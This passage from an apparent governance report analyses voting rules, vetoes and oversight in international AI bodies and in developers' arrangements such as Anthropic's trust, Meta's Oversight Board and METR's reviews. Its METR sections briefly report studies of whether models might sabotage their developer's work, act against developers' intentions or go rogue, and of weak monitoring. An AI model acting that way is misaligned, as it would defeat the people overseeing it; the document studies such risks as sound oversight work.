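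Members have more leverage if they can get AI technology elsewhere. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO, which the agreement allows. But the United States has drafted a warning that countries that also join the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. If the United States acts on it, Kazakhstan can still threaten to leave WAICO, but it can no longer play the two suppliers off against each other as a member of both groups. Leaving WAICO also requires at least a year's notice.

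India has so far stayed out of WAICO, but Sytnik thinks it might join if the organization proves truly multilateral and gives its members real influence over decisions. India is large enough to wait and see how the council behaves, but a small country that waits may find that the early members have already divided up the training places.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

A weaker state has a larger audience at the UN but less to decide. The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025.

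The panel's 40 experts choose two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the experts review existing research and produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can add briefs on particular themes as they see fit. Up to twice a year, they also update governments and hear their views.

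This gives governments a hearing while the experts keep control of the text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report line by line and by consensus. A small island state can therefore defend a sentence about rising seas, but an oil exporter can also delay it. A weak state that trusts the AI experts is probably better off without line-by-line approval, because stronger states have more people to send to a long drafting session.

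Governments had more control over who sits on the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the 40 members despite strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have stopped the appointments. The vote was a rare case of weaker states overruling the strongest AI power. They could do this partly because the panel reviews existing research and so needs little from the American government. It would be in a much weaker position if it had to test unreleased American models.

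The United States also had little to lose, since the panel's reports don't oblige it to act. Magliveras argues that the UN's AI initiatives can't lead to binding rules. He thinks WAICO might produce some, and that the UN would then find it hard to leave WAICO out of its discussions. If so, a small state's vote at WAICO in Shanghai could affect later UN discussions in Geneva.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat at the same table alongside companies, researchers and civil society. All 193 could attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. If each delegation had spoken for three minutes, the speeches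 would have taken just over eight hours, leaving little time for replies.

The people who run a meeting this large have much more influence than the average speaker. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two fairly small countries as an effort to move attention away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. The meeting had four themes, including closing the gap in AI skills and access between countries. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, the co-chairs invited governments and other organisations to apply to help chair the discussions of these themes. Helping to chair one of these discussions is probably worth more to a small delegation than giving a speech.

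The Dialogue ended with a co-chairs' summary of the main discussions and the points on which views seemed to be converging. El Salvador's ambassador therefore helped decide how to describe the world's views on AI. Such a summary is hard to block because it is the co-chairs' account of the meeting, not a promise by the governments that attended. A government that dislikes it can complain or lobby the co-chairs to mention its view. But the summary is also easy to ignore, because it doesn't require any government to change its policy.

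### The OECD's partnership

SESEC describes WAICO as developing countries' counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has worked within the OECD since 2024. Most OECD members are rich democracies, but the partnership also includes non-OECD countries such as India and Brazil. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both the partnership and WAICO.

A country's influence depends on whether it is also a member of the OECD. The OECD's founding convention of 1960 gives each member one vote and normally requires all members to agree to a decision or recommendation. A member that abstains doesn't block the text, but the text doesn't apply to that member. Iceland, which is in the OECD, could therefore block a formal recommendation on AI, or abstain and let it apply only to others.

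Brazil can argue its case in the partnership, but it has no vote in the OECD's council, which adopts formal recommendations. Its position is a little like Norway's in Brussels, except that OECD recommendations aren't binding, so having no vote does much less harm. The lack of a vote could still matter if many of Brazil's trading partners wrote a recommendation into law and expected Brazilian companies to comply.

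### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the arrangement also included a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that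 no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

These accounts describe subjects and broad aims, but no rule for adding a subject to the agenda, settling a disagreement or answering a message about an incident. Voting rules would add little anyway, because with two members a majority has to be unanimous. Either side can therefore block a joint decision, though it can't stop the other from acting alone.

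A duty to answer could make more difference. Suppose an AI agent that seems to come from an American company is attacking Chinese hospitals. If China reports this through the incident channel, it needs a reply within hours rather than at the next meeting. A rule could require the government that receives a report to acknowledge it, name someone responsible and say what it is doing. Both governments would keep their freedom to act, and each would quickly notice if the other stopped replying.

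Written terms would also help, because if one side later thinks the other has broken the promise about military decisions, they will first have to agree on what the promise was. Vague or unwritten commitments are easier to make, though, so two governments that distrust each other may prefer to start with those.

Other states have no guaranteed voice in these talks. A country whose hospitals are under attack would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to raise the matter. Sytnik wonders whether China will use WAICO as a bargaining chip with the United States. If it does, WAICO's smaller members might gain something, because China would need them to stay. But China might also trade away something they wanted, such as access to a Chinese model, in a meeting they didn't attend.

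### Proposals for a stronger body

Some proposals would give a joint body real power over the development of AI. In May 2026 OpenAI suggested a global body led by the United States with China as a member. Under that description, the United States might only chair the meetings, or it might control the agenda and most of the votes. If it also agreed on positions with its allies beforehand, China would be roughly where Russia was in the Permanent Joint Council. American officials would worry about ending up in the same position if the United States joined WAICO. Each country would find it easiest to welcome the other into a body that it leads itself.

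*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers who wanted to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research, and check compliance by tracking AI chips.

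The summaries of both proposals describe powers but not voting rules. The effect of any voting rule would depend heavily on the fallback, which is whether development is paused or permitted when a vote fails. If ten states took part and a decision needed two thirds of them, seven could pass it and four could block it, leaving the fallback in place.

The same voting rule can protect a developer or restrict it, depending on the default. If training may go ahead unless the body orders a pause, any four states can block the pause, so a country that hosts a large AI company needs only three others on its side. If nobody may train a large model until the body gives permission, any four states can keep that limit in place.

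A weak state that mainly fears a dangerous AI system should therefore prefer a rule that bans such systems by default, and lets the members lift the ban, over one that allows them until the members suspend permission. A weak state that mainly fears falling behind might prefer the opposite. It might also want any limit to expire after a few years unless the members renew it, so that the leading countries can't use the limit to keep their lead.

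The same choice arises in a network of safety institutes. If any one institute could order a pause, every country with an institute could veto the others' large training runs, which the United States and China would be unlikely to accept. If all the institutes had to agree, a developer's own government could protect the developer by telling its institute to refuse. Requiring agreement from more than one institute but not all of them would avoid both problems in principle, but the institute examining the model would still depend on the host country for access.

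### Including a power that might block

A treaty that limits AI development achieves little if a country that can build the most advanced systems stays outside it. This gives the United States and China a strong case for a veto, or at least for a rule under which few decisions can pass against them. Forethought lists high compliance among the advantages of unanimity, and governments are indeed more likely to carry out a decision they agreed to. A vote of 36 to 2 to limit training would have little effect if the two votes against came from the United States and China.

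For some decisions, the risk that one state will block action is worse than the risk of leaving a state out. The UN could appoint its scientific panel without American consent, and there might have been no panel if it had waited for that consent. Bodies that collect evidence, train officials or publish warnings can do useful work without every major power, so they have less reason to give any one power a veto.

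Adding members can also reduce the power of existing ones. If all 38 WAICO founders joined, followed by the G7 countries, blocking a decision would take 16 of 45 members. The 13 African members on SESEC's list, who could block decisions before the G7 joined, would no longer have enough votes to do so alone, and nor would the seven newcomers. If the 27 EU countries joined instead, blocking would take 22 of 65 members, so the EU could block any decision on its own. WAICO is in principle open to every state, but the council has to approve new members, and those with a blocking minority may be reluctant to give it up.

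A body can also reduce the risk of deadlock by making some actions go ahead unless a large majority objects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at short notice. The inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so even a small state's request takes 31 votes to stop. A similar rule for AI could let any member demand a check on a data centre without letting that member decide what happens afterwards.

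The inspected country would still have to let the inspectors in, and a small state might be afraid to request an inspection. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Some may have feared retaliation, or public embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. An AI treaty could reduce that fear by letting the inspectors start a check themselves when a member gives them evidence in confidence.

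## AI developers sharing oversight with partners, trustees and regulators

Outsiders who want to oversee an AI company depend on its cooperation, because the company holds the model, runs most of the tests on it and decides when to release it. Several developers have nevertheless given other people a part in their oversight. The developer is usually the stronger party in these arrangements, since it could release its models without them and accept some damage to its reputation.

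| Body | Who sits on it | What it can delay or stop | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI | A model's release, on paper | The two companies |
| Expert panel on AGI (ended 2026) | Independent experts | OpenAI's claim to have built AGI | The two companies |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees, when full | Nothing directly, but it elects directors of Anthropic | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large majority without the trustees |
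| Oversight Board | Outside experts | Meta's decision on a single post | Meta, the board and the trustees who fund it, together |
| METR's reviews | Researchers from a non-profit | Nothing | METR and the company, each time |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | Nothing directly, but it can alert the European Commission | EU lawmakers |

### A test that skipped the safety board

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and used OpenAI's models in its own products. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was due for a joint review before its first release or its use in another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. By 2023 they had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

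In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and without telling the users. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

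If this is right, Microsoft overrode OpenAI. Microsoft had the users and a working copy of the model, so it could act alone. OpenAI had a seat on the board and objected, but it apparently had no way to switch off a test running in Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft's own account could still be accurate, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 properly before its public release in 2023. But a review board can stop a release only if the party that wants to go ahead respects the rule or lacks a copy of the model.

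### Who may declare AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI gave outsiders a much narrower job. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration it made that it had achieved AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early. Documents for OpenAI's investors had at one point tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, according to a history of the clause by the programmer Simon Willison.

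The panel protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI when it suited OpenAI, but it did very little for anyone else. It could act only after OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI, so OpenAI could build an extremely capable system and avoid review by not making the claim. The same agreement also made a declaration less consequential by extending Microsoft's rights through 2032, including rights to models built after AGI.

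The AGI clause ended in April 2026, when Willison wrote its history. There is no sign that the panel ever had a claim to examine. The panel existed only in a contract between two companies, so they could remove the need for it without asking anyone else.

### Trustees who choose directors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a more permanent arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to balance profit against the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this wasn't enough because the form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. They therefore set up a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect one of the five directors at first and a majority later.

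In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that Anthropic's trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had elected most of the board. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had elected. The board would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the whole process could easily take longer than releasing a model.

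Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gives the trust more power. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts the trust among several "veto points" on big advances in capability, along with senior executives and the board. But he also points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the trust's veto is closer to a voice.

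Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust will generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and the other shareholders elect three. The trust's majority therefore depends on the seventh director, whom it nominates but who can't take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic is putting its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

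The trust and the founders each have a veto over the deciding seat. If they can't agree on a new director, the seat may stay empty and the board could split three to three. A tie was already possible in early October, because one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. Under the rules that applied before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If that rule still applies after the sale, an empty seat will suit the founders better than the trust, and the founders will have less reason to compromise on a candidate.

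### Who can overrule the trustees

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes three ways to amend the trust's terms. The trustees and stockholders could amend them together. The trustees and directors could also do so together, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the terms without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called a failsafe for the stockholders. The required majority would increase as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

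Critics thought the failsafe might make the trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, raised the worry that investors could override it. According to an update to the post, the news that the trust would soon elect three of five directors was reassuring, but not about the risk of an override. The post also noted that Anthropic's executives had picked the first trustees.

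The 2026 filing makes outside investors a much smaller threat. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that share. If a majority decides, four founders can outvote all the other shareholders, and the public's shares have a Banzhaf index of zero on these matters. But the founders' share doesn't elect the trust's directors.

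Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting Anthropic's founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees will get their own class of stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. This arrangement protects the trust from shareholders who care only about profit, but gives the final decision to the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

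There is a case for setting out employees' power in a written rule. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, he returned, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes these events and reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors the same thing couldn't happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote on Altman, but they had enough power to bring him back. If employees will have this power anyway, a written rule at least lets trustees know how much support they need before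 they start a dispute.

In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but the trust matters most if they are not, or if they misjudge a risk in good faith. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The trust doesn't seem to have faced such a test in public yet.

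### Binding rulings on single posts at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record, having taken cases since 2020. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its members are outsiders, such as lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and Meta pays for it through a separate trust.

The board's charter lets it make binding decisions on individual posts but only advise Meta on the rules that apply to billions of them. When the board decides that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. When it recommends a policy change, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may refuse. Meta can also ask the board for a longer advisory opinion on a policy.

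A ruling on one case can still influence what the company does. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite ones. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook set the suspension at two years. In 2024 the board criticised Meta's policy on manipulated video as incoherent, and Meta soon announced that it would label much more AI-generated material instead of removing it.

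By the board's count, Meta has fully or partly carried out, or reported progress on, about three quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. This figure is respectable but hard to interpret, because a clearer notice to users counts the same as a change to the rules on political speech, and Meta may never finish carrying out a recommendation listed as "in progress". Board members may also learn which recommendations Meta will accept and make more of those.

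The board also has no right to be heard before Meta changes a policy. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later said that Meta had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure, and it could ask Meta to study the effects. The charter also gives the board no say in whether Meta should release a new AI model.

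### Reviewers who see more than they can publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and reviews what developers write about their dangers, but it can't stop or delay anything. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the first version and then Anthropic's revision. A similar exchange followed when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. In practice, Anthropic acts as if it had a duty to answer METR, although it took this on voluntarily and could stop.

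In August 2026, Anthropic issued a 186-page report on three kinds of catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its most critical review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that October. It covered the first kind, the risk that models act against their developers' or users' intentions.

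METR agreed that this risk was probably low, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

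This last point supports letting outsiders see confidential material, since a reader of the public report would have formed too favourable an opinion. METR could say publicly that its opinion had changed, but readers had no way to check the examples and judge whether METR was right.

The problem was worse in METR's next report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Under the terms described in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's summary, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important to those conclusions.

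Anthropic used its right extensively. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that the company had removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was missing. METR added a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

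Other companies have asked for less secrecy, at least on other subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. So Anthropic can be fairly open about one risk and very guarded about another. The more guarded report concerned its most valuable commercial secrets.

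### Controlling information to control the agenda

An AI developer can often keep a subject off the agenda without any formal right to do so, because nobody else knows the subject exists. If only Anthropic knows that a model behaved oddly in a test, the trustees, METR and the government can't ask about it.

Many of these arrangements also depend on the developer to take the first step. Microsoft and OpenAI set the thresholds that sent a model to their safety board. OpenAI had to declare AGI before the experts could meet. Meta has to request a policy opinion, and Anthropic decides which risks its reports cover. A developer that takes these steps late or never can receive very little criticism, even if it sincerely wants it.

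Anthropic can judge for itself whether its own conditions have been met. After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its scaling policy. Her opinion did not trigger any action, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

Letting a reviewer choose what to examine makes it harder for a company to hide bad results. Suppose a company has run ten tests of a model, two had alarming results, and the reviewer has time to study five. The company could leave out both bad results if it picked the five, but a reviewer picking five at random would have a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 56/252, because 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain neither). For this to work, the reviewer needs a full list of the tests and the right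 to choose from it, but not the power to stop the release.

McCandlish answered the complaint about redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

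His argument about rivals is good, and it would apply even to a company with no interest in profit, but it only justifies keeping the details from competitors. Anthropic could show the removed passages to a regulator or to a second group of reviewers bound to secrecy, who could report whether METR had read them fairly. Under the present terms, Anthropic also decides which passages are really dangerous to publish. Someone else could make that decision, since the company has an obvious interest in the outcome.

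METR has interests too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but that companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A reviewer that offends a company may not be invited back. That risk doesn't seem to have made METR timid. It published an unflattering review in October and an alarming report in November, just as Anthropic was preparing its share sale. Anthropic would also lose something by shutting METR out, because people would ask why. As in the harbour model, the company will put up with criticism as long as it gains more from the reviewer's credibility than it loses from the embarrassment.

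### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, while President Trump and the chipmaker Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Anthropic's plan includes embedding outside evaluators in the laboratories. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that it will admit these evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will carry out the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does.

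A developer should find it much harder to withhold information from an evaluator who works in its building than from one who receives a finished report. McCandlish himself argues that the more access reviewers have, the more clearly they see the situation and the better they can warn of problems. On-site evaluators could watch tests as they happen and learn from employees which results worried them. They might notice a danger months before anyone wrote it down.

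The evaluators' influence would still depend on the details of their contract. If Anthropic can choose them, end their access and edit their reports, they will mostly be well-informed advisers. They would be in a stronger position if an outside body appointed them for a fixed term and they could take an urgent concern straight to the trustees or a regulator. They could also have a right to delay a release for, say, two weeks while the board considered a written warning. This would be much weaker than a veto, but a developer racing its competitors would want to avoid a two-week delay by resolving the evaluators' concerns beforehand.

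### Regulators who depend on the developer's evidence

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. If they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at European level, they can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it, but it isn't obliged to do any of this. The panel therefore has a voice in decisions that the Commission makes.

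The panel can start this process without a developer's permission, unlike the experts who were to verify AGI. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. But it needs some grounds for suspicion to do either, and will struggle to find any about a model that a company uses only internally. An evaluator inside the company who was free to talk to the panel would help a great deal.

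Anthropic circulated a draft AI bill in the US Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators who test models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

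Such a rule allows release by default, so the developer wins if the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. The developer also holds most of the evidence. If a court interpreted "imminent" risk as "likely" risk, a government that estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would lose its case, though almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing. A bill could reduce the developer's advantage by requiring it to hand over its tests and internal warnings as soon as the government files a case, or by suspending the release for a few weeks until the court decides.

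Nathan Calvin objected that the bill seemed to set what Mowshowitz calls, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an "enormously high bar" for government action. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure that passing the bill would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Amodei replied to Calvin at length, listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting a California AI safety law. Mowshowitz accepts that these were real sacrifices. They are good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but the bill would also apply to developers with worse intentions.

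The better argument for the court is that governments can abuse a power to block models. An administration could use it to punish a company that had refused a contract or embarrassed the president. Anthropic has some experience of this, since Amodei's list includes a clash with the US defence department. A judge could protect against such abuse just as well by reviewing the government's order a few days after it took effect. The model would stay blocked during the review, so the government would not have to wait for a ruling before acting.

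### Seats for users and the public

Nobody on these bodies represents the people who use AI or who might lose their jobs to it. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests with those of people the company's conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, so everyone else has to rely on the directors and trustees to consider their interests.

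Some reformers would let users elect a director, or would put policy questions to a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Developers have tried milder versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. The participants could influence how that model behaved, but had no say over whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

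Facebook once went much further. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to treat the result as binding if at least 30 per cent of users took part. In November 2012 the company proposed several changes, including abolishing these votes, and users voted on the proposal that December. About 88 per cent of voters opposed it, but only some 670,000 of a billion users had voted, far fewer than the 300 million or so required. Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted the changes.

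A panel of a few hundred citizens chosen by lot would avoid the turnout problem, and its members would have time to hear from experts. It would still face the other difficulties, because the developer would write the briefing papers and choose the questions. The citizens would need their own staff, the right to call witnesses from inside the company, and the right to choose at least one question a year. Facebook's users had none of these, and the company could also take away their vote.
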